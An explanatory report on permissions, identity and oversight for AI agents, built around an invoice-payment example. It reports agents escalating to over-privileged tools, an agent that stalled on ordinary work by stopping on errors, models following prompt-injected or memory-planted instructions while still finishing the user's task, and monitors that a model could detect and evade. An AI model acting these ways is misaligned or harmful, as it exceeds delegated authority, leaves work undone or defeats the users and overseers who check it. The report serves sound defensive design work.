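Agents may choose over-privileged tools because they lack information about which tools are powerful. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, with the same 544 tasks, eight models and 27,456 runs. They added a note to each tool's description that gave its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. In one task, the agent has to change an employee's manager and can either use the normal personnel system, with its checks and notifications, or write directly to the database.

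The notes reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, from 38.4% to 19.1% for Qwen3.5-397B. For four models, however, most of the improvement was only a delay. The agent tried each of the three ordinary tools once and then used a powerful one, although retrying any of the ordinary tools would have worked. Combining the notes with an instruction to use the least privilege had a larger effect, raising the share of tasks that Qwen3.5-397B completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%.

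An agent that avoids using excess privileges can also leave work undone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made over-privileged choices in only 1.5% of tasks but completed just 19.9% of all tasks, because it usually stopped and reported errors instead of trying again. Dana might prefer an error report to a direct change in the database, but would still have to do the work.

These rates may not hold in a real office, because the models are older than today's best and every ordinary tool in the main test failed on its first use. When Parkinson and colleagues removed the errors, two smaller Qwen models used a powerful tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of tasks. Still, *FORTIS* (2026), a separate benchmark, also found that models used more privilege than they needed in ordinary use, without any attack. Some models used a tool that covered many resources because the request involved several items, even though they could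 have handled the items one by one. Others used a more powerful tool because a weaker one lacked an optional feature.

Under the device model, an agent may try to leave its profile because the payment system was briefly unavailable, even though nothing is wrong with the agent. Under the delegate model, agents exceed their authority partly as a predictable response to errors, not just through occasional slips. Under the dual model, an agent that encounters an error while using Dana's rights might retry with its own, which would be a new form of the confused deputy problem. In all three models, the safest remedy is not to give the agent permission to use the powerful tool, because notes and instructions only make the agent less likely to use it.

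### Why a permitted act may not serve the delegator

Every harmful payment that got through in these examples was in G but not in V. The guard worked correctly, since it was designed to compare each request with the permissions, and these requests matched.

Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, in which an agent uses access it already has to go beyond its assigned task. In a containment failure, the agent instead defeats a security control. Bhushan points out that neither authentication nor a valid token proves a particular call matches what the person delegated.

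Bhushan's remedy is a verifiable record that links every action back to the original delegation. This would expose a sub-agent that acts without any authority from Dana. But it would show nothing wrong with the payment for the second order, because Dana delegated invoice 1189, the agent had a valid token, and the amount was within the grant. For human agents, the law partly fills this gap with a duty of loyalty, but a token has no equivalent.

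A guard could try to test for purpose directly. Zhou and Zhang describe Task Shield, which checks whether an action contributes to the user's task. This check should block a password change during a payment task, but it would probably allow the €2,950 payment for invoice 1188, because the task is to prepare a payment for that invoice.

Dana also can't infer from a finished job that the agent did nothing else. In *INFUSE* (2026), a prompt-injection benchmark, attacks compromised 19.6% of attacked runs on average. GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as steps the task required and carried them out alongside the real work. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who looked only at the result would usually have seen nothing wrong.

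### Keeping credentials out of the model's reach

The AIMS rule that keeps credentials away from the language model is a strong defence against theft, because an attacker can't extract a token with hidden text and then use it from another machine. Kasselman and colleagues add that the rule prevents the model from "using" the credentials, but this is true only in a narrow sense, because the model still chooses the calls and the program around it attaches the credentials to them.

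*Bad Memory* (July 2026) illustrates how different the two problems are. It tested what happens when someone plants malicious text in the files that an agent uses as memory, with ten trials per attack. The stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Opus, never disclosed credentials. Yet a planted instruction to use a tool without authorisation succeeded at a high rate on almost every model, including these two. The experiment relied on the models to protect the credentials, so it didn't test separation, but an agent can evidently misuse its tools even when its credentials are safe.

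Separation alone stops none of the three cases, because the payment for the wrong invoice, the payment with the altered amount and the two halves of invoice 1190 would all go out with proper credentials. It also gives the company a place outside the model to check each call. The Frontier Model Forum recommends such limits because manipulating the text the model reads cannot override them. These limits are only as good as the rules the company sets, but companies should require separation anyway, since a stolen token would let an attacker bypass the agent altogether.

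### Tracking where information came from

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before the data can influence an action or leave the system. CaMeL, one of the best-known designs, turns the user's command into a short program in a restricted language. An interpreter then runs the program and records where each value came from. For invoice 1188, the program might look like this:

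```
invoice  = read_invoice(1188)
order    = read_order(invoice.order_number)
supplier = read_supplier(order.supplier)
prepare_payment(supplier.account, invoice.amount)
```

CaMeL separates planning from data processing, so it writes this program before anything reads the invoice. Text hidden in the invoice can't add a line that sends mail or changes a bank account. It can still affect the values extracted from the invoice, so the interpreter tracks them.

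In a simple version, values from sources that the company trusts get the label 1, and all others get 0. A value that depends on several others gets the lowest of their labels:

ℓ(f(x₁, …, xₙ)) = min(ℓ(x₁), …, ℓ(xₙ)).

A strict policy would require a label of 1 for both the account and the amount of a payment. An invoice agent's purpose is to let documents from outsiders influence payments, so under that policy it could never pay anyone. The amount comes from the invoice, and so does the order number the program uses to look up the supplier's account.

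The company therefore needs exceptions, called endorsement, where a policy lets less trusted data influence a protected decision. For example, the payment system could accept the amount on an invoice if it is no higher than the value of the goods in the warehouse's delivery record. That would block both the €2,950 payment and the payment for the second order. The delivery check would work just as well without labels, but the labels show the company where it needs such a check.

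Zhou and Zhang offer a useful principle for writing these exceptions. A source may provide evidence for a choice that the delegator has already allowed, but it may not allow new ones. For example, an invoice may supply an amount within Dana's grant but may not add a recipient. They also warn against relying on a restricted format. If the agent asks an outside source whether the goods have arrived, even a "yes" or "no" answer can determine whether €4,600 is paid.

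Labels can't reveal that a value is false, either. Kim and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from the injection of malicious data, in which the attacker supplies no instruction, only data such as a false value for a financial transaction. For example, a dishonest supplier can print the wrong amount on an invoice. The label would correctly mark the amount as untrusted, but someone would still have to check whether it was right.

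Information-flow control is better suited to protecting secrets. The Fides system tracks the confidentiality of data as well as its trustworthiness. The company could label each supplier's bank details so that they may go only to that supplier and the payment system. This would stop an agent from leaking other suppliers' details by combining its own right to read the whole register with Dana's permission to write to one supplier. It works only if the labels are right and stay attached when the agent summarises the data, stores it in memory or passes it to another agent.

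The method does little about misread instructions and unintended routes. Dana is a trusted source, so a program that leaves out the credit note or splits invoice 1190 into two payments is based on trusted instructions. The company still needs exact task grants and limits on the total for each invoice to handle such cases.

CaMeL also reduces the agent's flexibility. In effect, it gives the agent a fixed function for one task, which makes the device model's assumption nearly true for that task. But the program for invoice 1188 would fail on invoice 1189, because it has no step for a missing order number. Some tasks, including some in AgentDyn, also depend on legitimate instructions from outsiders, such as a supplier's request to quote a particular reference. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that look for another permitted way to finish when a restriction blocks the current plan. One of them,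 APPA, continues the work in isolated branches and lets the company's policy govern the recovery.

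## What happens when the agent changes after approval

Test results on how often an agent follows planted text or chooses over-privileged tools apply only to the model tested, as it was on that date. Dana's company might test and approve the invoice agent in March, and by October be running software that has the same name but behaves quite differently. Capability drift is any change after approval in what an agent can do or tends to do.

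### Five sources of drift

| What changes | Example for the invoice agent | Who makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| The language model | a new version replaces the old one | the model's provider |
| Tools and skills | the agent gains a skill (a reusable package of instructions and code) for supplier disputes | the company |
| Standing instructions | "stop if two orders match" becomes "use the more recent order" | the company |
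| Memory | the agent stores a note that Dana usually picks the later order | the agent, as it works |
| Tool definitions | a tool for checking bank accounts starts to work differently under the same name | the tool's vendor |

The agent's permissions can stay the same through all five changes. With the old instructions, the agent stopped at invoice 1189 because two open orders for €4,600 matched it. With the new instructions, it prepares a payment, and the payment system accepts the request because the amount is below €5,000. The note about Dana's habits could have the same effect without anyone editing anything.

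### The same permissions with a stronger model

A stronger model can do more with the permissions it already has. Let Π(m) be the set of plans that model m can find and carry out, and let A(π) be the set of permissions that plan π needs. An agent with permissions G can complete the plans π in Π(m) for which A(π) ⊆ G. If a new model finds more plans, this set can grow even though G doesn't. For example, the agent's permission to prepare payments of up to €5,000 was always enough to split invoice 1190, for €7,400, into two payments, but perhaps the old model never tried it.

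OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in March the company's agents completed, without help, 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October, the figure was 46%. Researchers handed these tasks to the agents, so better tools or a different mix of tasks may explain part of the rise. The agents still failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running trained models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

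A company can't rely on one average to judge what an agent can now do with its access. Better tests may not solve this problem, because *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Whether a stronger model calls for a new review depends on why the company accepted the permissions. If it assumed the worst, it was already prepared for a queue of wrong payments of up to €5,000 each, and a stronger model doesn't raise that limit. If it relied on the old model being unable to find a way around rule R3, that reason for approving the permissions no longer holds. A stronger model may also produce wrong payments that look more convincing to the person who releases them. But it may make fewer mistakes, which is a good reason to upgrade.

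### How much behaviour changes between versions

An upgrade that improves the average can still make an agent worse at particular tasks. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, gave three successive OpenAI models the same 900 test items, 50 times each. They counted an item as reliably changed if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference passed a statistical test. These are the results for the move from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol:

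| Type of test | Change in average score | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| Following precise instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

When Xu and Wu shuffled the two models' labels to remove any real difference, their method found almost no changed items, so the changes in the table are very unlikely to be noise. However, they chose tests on which the models did neither almost perfectly nor very badly, so the shares of changed items would probably be smaller for routine work. The items were also single questions, not long tasks with tools.

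The drop in instruction-following shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04 when the scoring ignored small differences in format. Those differences might not matter to a person reading the answer, but a payment system could reject a request because of a misplaced comma.

Going back to the old model can also introduce errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Upgrading from Llama 3 to 3.1 turned 6.7% of the old model's correct judgements into errors, while downgrading did the same to 21.8% of the new model's. A company that has adapted its work to the new version therefore needs to test a rollback as well.

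Editing a prompt has similarly mixed effects. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) tracks individual answers across successive revisions and warns that newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones, leaving average accuracy almost unchanged.

An agent's inclinations can change as well as its skill. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed (cited in Kaplan, 2026, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*).

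### The device answer: check the software again

Under the device model, the company approved a particular thing, so it has to confirm that the same thing is still running. The basic tool for this is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. If even one character of the file changes, so does the code.

The Coalition for Secure AI wants agents with demanding tasks to have a signed manifest, which lists the hash of the approved code, its version and who signed it. Attestation then provides evidence, checked by another system, about which software is running and where. In its strongest form it works like this:

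1. The company builds the invoice agent, calculates the hashes and signs the manifest.
2. The agent starts in a protected area of the processor, which other software on the machine can't tamper with.
3. The hardware creates a new key and signs a statement that links the key to a measurement of the loaded code.
4. An attestation service compares the measurement with the manifest. If they match, it issues a short-lived credential for that key.
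5. The payment system verifies the credential and the attestation before it accepts a request.

If the check fails, the coalition's design blocks high-impact actions and triggers revocation.

AIMS makes such checks, which it calls posture assessment, part of issuing and renewing credentials. It lists possible evidence, such as hardware statements, software measurements, configuration and where the program runs. The result can determine whether the agent gets a credential, what information it contains about the agent and how long it lasts. If credentials lasted one hour and every renewal required a check, a modified program would lose access within about an hour. But AIMS doesn't prescribe any particular evidence, so a company could follow it and check only which server the program is on.

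A manifest can cover the agent's standing instructions and tool list if they are in files that the company measures. Memory is harder to cover because it changes every day, so it has no approved hash. Otsuka and colleagues describe AuditableLLM, a system that records each update to a model in a chain of entries, each including a hash of the one before. A company could keep the agent's memory in a similar chain. An investigator could then detect later tampering, but would still have to read the entries to judge whether they were sensible.

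### When the provider replaces the model

Suppose the invoice agent's program runs on the company's own server and calls a model at an outside provider by name. On Tuesday night, the provider puts a new version behind that name. On Wednesday morning, the agent's credential comes up for renewal:

1. The provisioning service measures the program, the instructions and the tool list.
2. All the hashes match the manifest, because none of those files has changed.
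3. The service renews the credential.
4. The program sends invoice 1189 to the provider, and the new model decides what to do with it.

The check worked correctly, but it didn't measure the model. AIMS places the language model outside the agent, as something the agent calls, so the identity belongs to the program around the model. Otsuka and colleagues argue more generally that current methods authenticate the "container" and not the model, the prompt or the intent behind the next action.

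| Question about the invoice agent | Can attestation on the company's server answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did the approved program start? | yes |
| Is it running on an approved machine? | yes |
| Are the instructions and tool list unchanged? | yes, if the company measures those files |
| Which model name does the program request? | yes, if the name is in a measured file |
| Which model actually answered? | no |
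| Will the agent handle invoice 1189 as it did last week? | no |

The company can ask for a dated version of the model instead of a general name, which at least prevents announced upgrades from arriving unnoticed. It still depends on the provider to keep that version unchanged. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) repeated an experiment with the same dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. A score for how strongly two parts of the system influenced each other averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in all eight June runs. The paper concludes that a silent model update is the only plausible explanation, but this is an inference from outside the provider, and a change in the software that serves the model might have produced the same result.

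*Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual test of several Claude models, provides weaker evidence. A database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 one day and failed one the next day. This is a single case, so ordinary variation between answers could explain it.

To close the gap, the provider would have to run the model in protected hardware and sign a statement about its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Otsuka and colleagues also describe SVIP, a method that uses a model's internal states to verify that a specific model produced an output. A company that runs a model with public weights on its own machines can more simply include the weights in its manifest.

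Even a complete match doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When one model, Qwen3.5-9B, reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked normal even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, it got steadily worse as the harmful share increased. A company that reduces reasoning to save money could therefore expose a problem that its earlier tests missed. The manifest should include the reasoning setting, and the tests should cover both modes.

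### Tools that change after approval

Suppose the agent uses a vendor's tool, reached through the Model Context Protocol, to confirm that a bank account belongs to a supplier. Programs that follow this protocol typically approve a tool once and don't recheck its full definition at every call. The vendor could later change its server to keep copies of all the bank details it receives. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) calls such a malicious change a "rug pull".

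The proposed Enhanced Tool Definition Interface requires the vendor to sign each tool's definition, which includes its description, inputs, outputs, permissions and version number. When the agent's program receives a new or updated definition, it verifies the signature and compares the version and hash with those the user approved. It requests approval again if the version is newer, or if the content has changed under the same version number. If the version is older, the company's policy determines whether to allow it.

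The definition can also include a hash of the tool's interface contract, which describes the requests it accepts and what it returns. This catches interface changes that the vendor leaves out of the readable description. But if the vendor secretly stores bank details without changing the interface, the signature, version and hash all still match.

One of Bhatt and colleagues' examples has this gap. A wallpaper tool, still labelled version 1.0, starts searching the user's documents for financial files and uploading them. If the tool's interface hasn't changed, the definition check won't reveal this. The program hosting the tool has to block the search by denying access to the documents, since the user never approved that access. Denying access wouldn't help with the bank account tool, because the company sends bank details to the vendor on purpose. ETDI is therefore better at catching forged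 definitions and declared changes than dishonest vendors.

Zhou and Zhang similarly conclude that a company has to reassess the permissions it granted if a tool begins forwarding data to an outside service, even if the tool's name and inputs are the same. They suggest comparing records of what the tool does across versions.

Companies can examine skills more closely because they usually have the instructions and code. Zhou and Zhang describe SkillGuard, which checks a running skill's actions against a manifest, and SkillScope, which replays tasks to find actions that a skill doesn't need.

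### The delegate answer: let the authority expire

The delegate model limits the damage from a change by giving the agent authority for one task at a time. Dana's task grant for invoices 1188 and 1189 ends on Friday. If the agent's AI model changes on Tuesday night, the new version can use the old grant for three days at most. After a material change, the company can also cancel all open grants and ask each clerk to consent again.

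However, an expiry date doesn't examine anything. On Monday, Dana sees a renewal screen with the same agent name and the same rights as last week, and clicks "renew". Nothing on the screen mentions the new model, and Dana couldn't test it anyway. If each renewal independently has a probability q of revealing a harmful change, the chance of finding it within n renewals is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 0.2, five renewals give a 67% chance of finding the change. If nobody re-examines the agent, q is zero and no number of renewals will reveal it. Shorter grants increase n but may reduce q if Dana stops reading the requests.

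Renewal becomes useful if somebody with the means to test the agent does so first. The company could run the new version on 200 past invoices and show Dana the result: "This agent has a new model. It prepared three payments that the previous version referred to Dana." Dana can judge that. Zhou and Zhang recommend recording which version of a grant authorised each operation. If the company records the agent's version in the grant as well, the payment system can refuse requests whenever

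v(now) ≠ v(approved).

This automatically requires new consent when the agent gets new instructions or tools. It doesn't help when the provider replaces the model without notice, because the version the company records stays the same.

The company also has to decide which changes are material. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) defines a behavioural shift as a change in some measure B that exceeds a threshold ε:

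|B(new) − B(old)| > ε.

The threshold ε depends on the measure and the application. Dana's company might set ε close to zero for payments to the wrong supplier, but it could tolerate a change of several percentage points in how often the agent asks about a missing order number.

### Monitoring behaviour

A test on fixed examples can detect some changes that hashes miss. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic: the share of requests for which two successive versions choose a different type of outcome. For the invoice agent, the outcomes might be preparing a payment, asking Dana or rejecting the invoice. If two versions differ on 9 of 200 past invoices, the drift is

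D = 9 / 200 = 4.5%.

A change isn't necessarily a failure, because on six of the nine invoices the new version may have found an order that the old one missed. *RADE* also notes that D ignores changes within the same type of outcome. If one version prepares €2,750 for invoice 1188 and the other prepares €2,500, D stays the same, so the company has to check amounts separately.

The 4.5% means little until the company knows how often the old version's outcomes change between runs on the same invoices. Kaplan therefore runs a null test, comparing two samples from the same model, before comparing different models. If rerunning the old invoice agent changes the outcome on 8 of the 200 invoices, a difference of 9 between versions is no evidence of drift. Repeating each test helps. Xu and Wu cite earlier research on smaller models in which testing each item only once missed 42% of the real changes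 and wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged items.

Kaplan's method detected shifts of a few percentage points with a modest number of questions. It also showed that harmful training affected some traits, such as a tendency to seek extra resources, much more than others, which an overall score would have hidden. That trait deserves its own test in an agent with access to company systems. The method could still fail if a model detects the test and behaves differently during it.

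The company can't simply send the uncertain cases to Dana either. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that the new model's confidence was the best predictor of which answers get worse after an update for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, but other signals did better for harder mathematics and code.

Monitoring live work creates many false alarms when real problems are rare. Suppose the agent prepares 400 payments a week and the monitor wrongly flags 2% of the normal ones. Staff get about 8 false alarms a week, or 104 a quarter. If one payment that quarter is bad, more than 99% of the alarms are false even if the monitor catches it. Staff may well have stopped checking alarms carefully before that payment appears.

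Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes slow drift easier to miss. Suppose the agent pays 2% of ambiguous invoices without asking Dana, and this share rises by one percentage point a week. After 20 weeks the share is 22%, but a monitor that compares each week with the previous one and alerts only on jumps of more than three points never sounds an alarm. If it compared each week with the first, it would sound an alarm in the fourth week of the rise.

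However, a fixed baseline eventually becomes outdated, for example when the company gains many new suppliers. Changing the agent's model can make it useless at once. *Recursive Governance* (2026) warns that comparing a new model with the old model's baseline can cause false alarms or a false sense of coverage. It proposes suspending the agent, discarding the baseline, building a new one, and reinstating the agent only after it passes validation. Agents in the two highest risk classes would get no exemptions.

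This rule is sound for announced upgrades, although the company needs someone to process invoices in the meantime. But nobody knows when to apply it to upgrades the provider doesn't announce. The company should therefore run a small fixed set of test invoices every night in a copy of the payment system, and treat an unexplained change in the results as if the provider had announced a new model.

### What should trigger a new review

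The models call for different reviews because the company or the clerk approved different things:

| Change | Device model | Delegate model | Dual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, or unexplained test results | repeat the approval tests before renewing the credential | pause open task grants and show clerks the new test results | stop the nightly run until the tests pass, then ask clerks for fresh consent |
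| New tool, skill or tool definition | review the function and fixed privileges | ask again if it allows new operations or sends data to someone new | review the agent's own rights and its ceiling, then any affected grants |
| Edited instructions | repeat the tests that the edit could affect | ask again if the edit changes choices that Dana expected to make | do both |
| Accumulated memory | inspect or clear it at fixed intervals | inspect it before renewing a grant | do both, with separate memories for the nightly run and clerks' tasks |

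The device model is the strictest in principle, since any change can undermine the approval of a fixed function. Memory is a problem under this model because the agent changes slightly with every invoice. The company must either prevent the agent from keeping notes or accept that its approval covers a range of behaviour. Under the delegate model, the company can ignore changes that don't affect Dana's task, but someone has to notice those that do. Under the dual model, the nightly run needs the stricter review because no clerk is there to notice a strange result.

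### Whether the changed agent keeps its identifier

One option is to end the agent's identity whenever its model changes. Otsuka and colleagues describe a design that includes a hash of the model's parameters in the identity record, so modifying the model invalidates the identity. This forces a review, because the new version has no rights until someone grants them. The design requires access to the parameters, which Dana's company doesn't have for a hosted model.

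AIMS instead keeps the identifier stable for the lifetime of the workload identity, because access decisions, delegation and logs depend on it. The Coalition for Secure AI similarly wants an identity that lasts for the agent's lifetime, with the versions of its code and model recorded alongside. The coalition also describes identities tied to one version of a model, such as a fraud-detection model that several customers share.

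Changing the identifier at every update would make the log harder to follow. An auditor reviewing a year of payments might have to match a dozen identifiers to one agent. It could also weaken rule R2, which bars whoever prepares a payment from releasing it. If the company later let agents release small payments, an agent could prepare one, be updated, and then release it under a new identifier, and the payment system would record two principals.

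The company would do better to keep the invoice agent's identifier, record the version with every action, and suspend the agent's rights after an upgrade until the new version passes review. The log then links payments made before and after the upgrade, but the old approval doesn't carry over to the new model. If the company turns the agent into one that negotiates with suppliers, it should register a new agent, because the purpose and the necessary rights have changed.

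## Who decides when an agent asks for more access

An agent can also ask for a right it doesn't have. Suppose invoice 1191, for €1,900, arrives with a bank account number that differs from the one in the supplier register. The agent concludes that the register is out of date and asks for permission to correct it.

Suppliers do change banks, so the request may be sensible. But a fraudster would also hope for it, because whoever gets a false account number into the register receives that supplier's payments from then on.

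### Whose approval counts

Under the device model, the request is a configuration change. An administrator has to add an editing tool, which requires a new review of the agent, and then add the editing right to the agent's fixed privileges. It helps that the administrator is under no pressure to pay invoice 1191, but they probably don't know the supplier. The new right would also cover every supplier and every later invoice, although the agent needs to make only one edit. Software already supports this kind of central control: a stable extension to the Model Context Protocol lets an organisation give people access to tool servers through its own login system, so they don't have to consent to each server separately.

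Under the delegate model, the agent's request to change supplier records goes to Dana, who has the right to change them. Even if Dana approves, the register will reject the edit, because the intersection rule requires the agent's ceiling to allow it too, and the company left changes to supplier records out of that ceiling.

Under the dual model, the approver depends on whose rights the request would extend. If the agent found the mismatch on its nightly run, it is asking for more baseline rights (B), so the administrator decides and Dana has no say. If it is working on Dana's task, Dana decides within the ceiling. The company has to keep these routes separate, or an agent refused by the administrator at night could ask Dana for the same access in the morning.

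| What would change | Who can approve it | What the approval affects |
|---|---|---|
| Task grant (M) | Dana | this task |
| Dana's own rights (D) | Dana's manager | everything Dana does |
| Agent's ceiling (C) | administrator | every task that anyone delegates to the agent |
| Baseline rights (B) | administrator, with the agent's sponsor | every nightly run |
| Company rules (P) | whoever is in charge of the rule, such as the head of finance | everything the rule covers |

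Often an agent doesn't need more access, so nobody has to approve it. Zhou and Zhang recommend that an agent first look for a plan that works within its existing rights, and propose an expansion only if it finds none. Here the agent can hold the invoice and report the mismatch, and Dana can correct the register. But suppose the company has dozens of such corrections a month. It gives the agent an editing tool and raises the ceiling on its rights, so that the agent may correct a supplier's account if Dana approves.

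### How the request reaches Dana

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the permissions part of the specification dated 28 July, describes how an agent's program can start with few scopes and add others when it needs them. It calls this step-up authorization. If the supplier register follows the protocol, the request goes like this:

1. The program sends the edit with its current token, which only allows reading.
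2. The register refuses with the error "insufficient_scope" and lists the scopes that the edit needs.
3. The program combines these scopes with those it requested earlier.
4. It asks the authorization server for a token with the combined set, and the server asks Dana to consent.
5. The program sends the edit again. If the register keeps refusing, the program gives up after a few attempts.

A program that acts for a user should attempt this procedure. One that acts on its own behalf may attempt it or stop at once. For the nightly run, stopping is better because nobody is there to consent.

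The third step is a union:

S(new) = S(old) ∪ S(needed).

This keeps the program from losing permissions it still uses, but it also means the procedure never removes a scope. If the agent needs to edit the register for one minute on Monday, its next token may still allow editing on Thursday. *CreepScope* (2026) measures the authority that agents retain after they have used it. It distinguishes authorization at each moment from least privilege over the whole life of a grant, and an agent can have the first without the second.

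Step-up authorization also doesn't establish whether Dana is still there. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) points out that the protocol has a standard error for a missing permission but none for a login that is too old. Another standard, RFC 9470, defines one, but the protocol hasn't adopted it. WorkOS sells login software, so it has an interest in pointing out this gap, but the gap does exist. If a program responded to an old login by requesting broader scopes, it could gain privileges while nobody was watching.

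A scope such as "edit suppliers" doesn't specify a supplier or an account. Rich Authorization Requests, the OAuth extension that put the invoice number into Dana's payment token, can describe the exact change:

```
{
  "type": "supplier_change",
  "actions": ["update"],
  "datatypes": ["bank_account"],
  "identifier": "supplier-417",
  "old_account_ending": "3007",
  "new_account_ending": "8841"
}
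```

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, specifies the extension. When the authorization server asks Dana for consent, it must present everything requested, including any ordinary scopes. It must also reject any request with fields it doesn't recognise.

A program can request more access than intended, because each action in an object applies to every data type in it. If the program adds "read" to the actions and "address" to the data types, it requests all four combinations, including the right to change addresses. To read addresses and update only bank accounts, it has to send two objects. Lodderstedt and colleagues also provide no general method for calculating whether one request covers more access than another, since each service defines its own fields. The register's developers have to write that comparison themselves.

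A service also needs a way to explain what was missing from a request. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a standard error for insufficient details. In the February version of the draft, the service can also return a corrected object for the program to use in its next request.

If Dana clicks "yes" to a confirmation in the agent's own chat window, Kasselman and colleagues don't count that as authorization. The program has to turn the click into a grant from the authorization server, for example by having the server send a notification to Dana's phone. They concede that the existing protocol for such notifications doesn't fit well with confirmations in the middle of a task.

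### Approving one edit or a whole plan

A just-in-time grant exists only while the agent needs it. The authorization server issues the right to edit supplier 417 when Dana approves, and the right ends with the edit. WorkOS recommends that each approval work once, expire quickly, and be tied to one user, one exact operation and a fresh login. The server ties the approval to the operation by storing a hash of the details Dana saw. Without that hash, the agent could get approval for a harmless change and use it to make a different one.

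Dana can instead approve a plan before the agent starts. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to ask people less often. A plan also shows Dana how the steps fit together, such as changing an account and then paying into it. But when the agent planned its work on invoice 1191, it hadn't yet read the invoice and couldn't know about the new account. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing in stages. Dana would first let the agent read only the invoice and the register, then decide on a plan based on what it found.

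### Consent fatigue

All of these mechanisms assume that Dana reads the request. NIST warned in August that relying too heavily on human approval creates "a severe risk of consent fatigue". It compares this to an attack on phone-based logins in which the attacker sends repeated notifications until the victim approves one. An agent that asks too often can train its user to click "allow" in the same way, without any attacker. Dana's logged approval is then poor evidence of what Dana meant to allow.

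The best published figures come from Anthropic and concern its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, compared with 3% of individual prompts.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most prompts are probably for safe commands. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

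Anthropic also ran the same commands through its automated reviewer, a language model that decides whether to block each one. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and people working on a stranger's code may take less care than with their own. Dana isn't a programmer and might find a change of bank account easier to judge than a shell command. Even so, the testers did so badly that a company shouldn't assume its clerks would do well.

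Many users choose not to be asked about at least some actions. Anthropic found that 62% had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose Dana's agent sends n permission requests a day, and one in 1,000 is harmful. Dana's chance of catching a harmful request, c(k), depends on how many requests came before it that day. Borrowing Anthropic's figures and simplifying them, let c(k) be 17% for the first 50 requests and 5% after that. The expected number of harmful requests that Dana approves in a year of 250 working days is

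250 × 0.001 × Σ (1 − c(k)), for k = 1 to n.

| Requests a day | Harmful requests a year | Dana catches | Dana approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 2.1 | 10.4 |
| 200 | 50.0 | 4.0 | 46.0 |

The share of harmful requests is invented, so the totals can't be used to predict what would happen in a real office, but the proportions are still informative. Going from 10 requests a day to 200 multiplies the harmful approvals by about 22, mostly because there are more requests. If Dana's attention never fell, the figure for 200 requests a day would be 41.5 instead of 46.

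Fatigue makes little difference here because people caught so few harmful requests even when they were fresh. Prompts therefore have to be easier to judge as well as fewer. The higher rejection rate for plans is encouraging, although people may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they noticed a danger.

### Systems that make part of the decision

According to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between repeated approvals and an automated review they can't inspect. Researchers have tried several ways to automate routine decisions and leave the rest to people.

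Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, separate requests that reduce an agent's authority from those that increase it. A language model reads the user's task and writes a policy, which is a list of permitted tool calls with limits on their arguments. As the agent learns more, the model proposes updates. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a solver, which is a program that checks logical statements, tests whether

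A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

If the new policy P′ only narrows the old one, it takes effect automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. For example, once the agent has read invoice 1191, an update that limits the payment to €1,900 would be a narrowing. Permission to edit supplier 417 would be an expansion, regardless of the model's argument for it.

The success rate of prompt injection fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, the collection of simulated jobs, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, another benchmark. Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo expanded the agent's access, so a person would have had few decisions to make.

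In the main tests, every expansion was approved to imitate a careless user, so most of the protection on AgentDojo came from the policy itself. A policy that never changed after the first draft reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate was zero, but Anthropic's testers suggest that ordinary users wouldn't review so carefully. The main tests also used GPT-4o, which is much older than today's models. Shi and colleagues say their system can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs.

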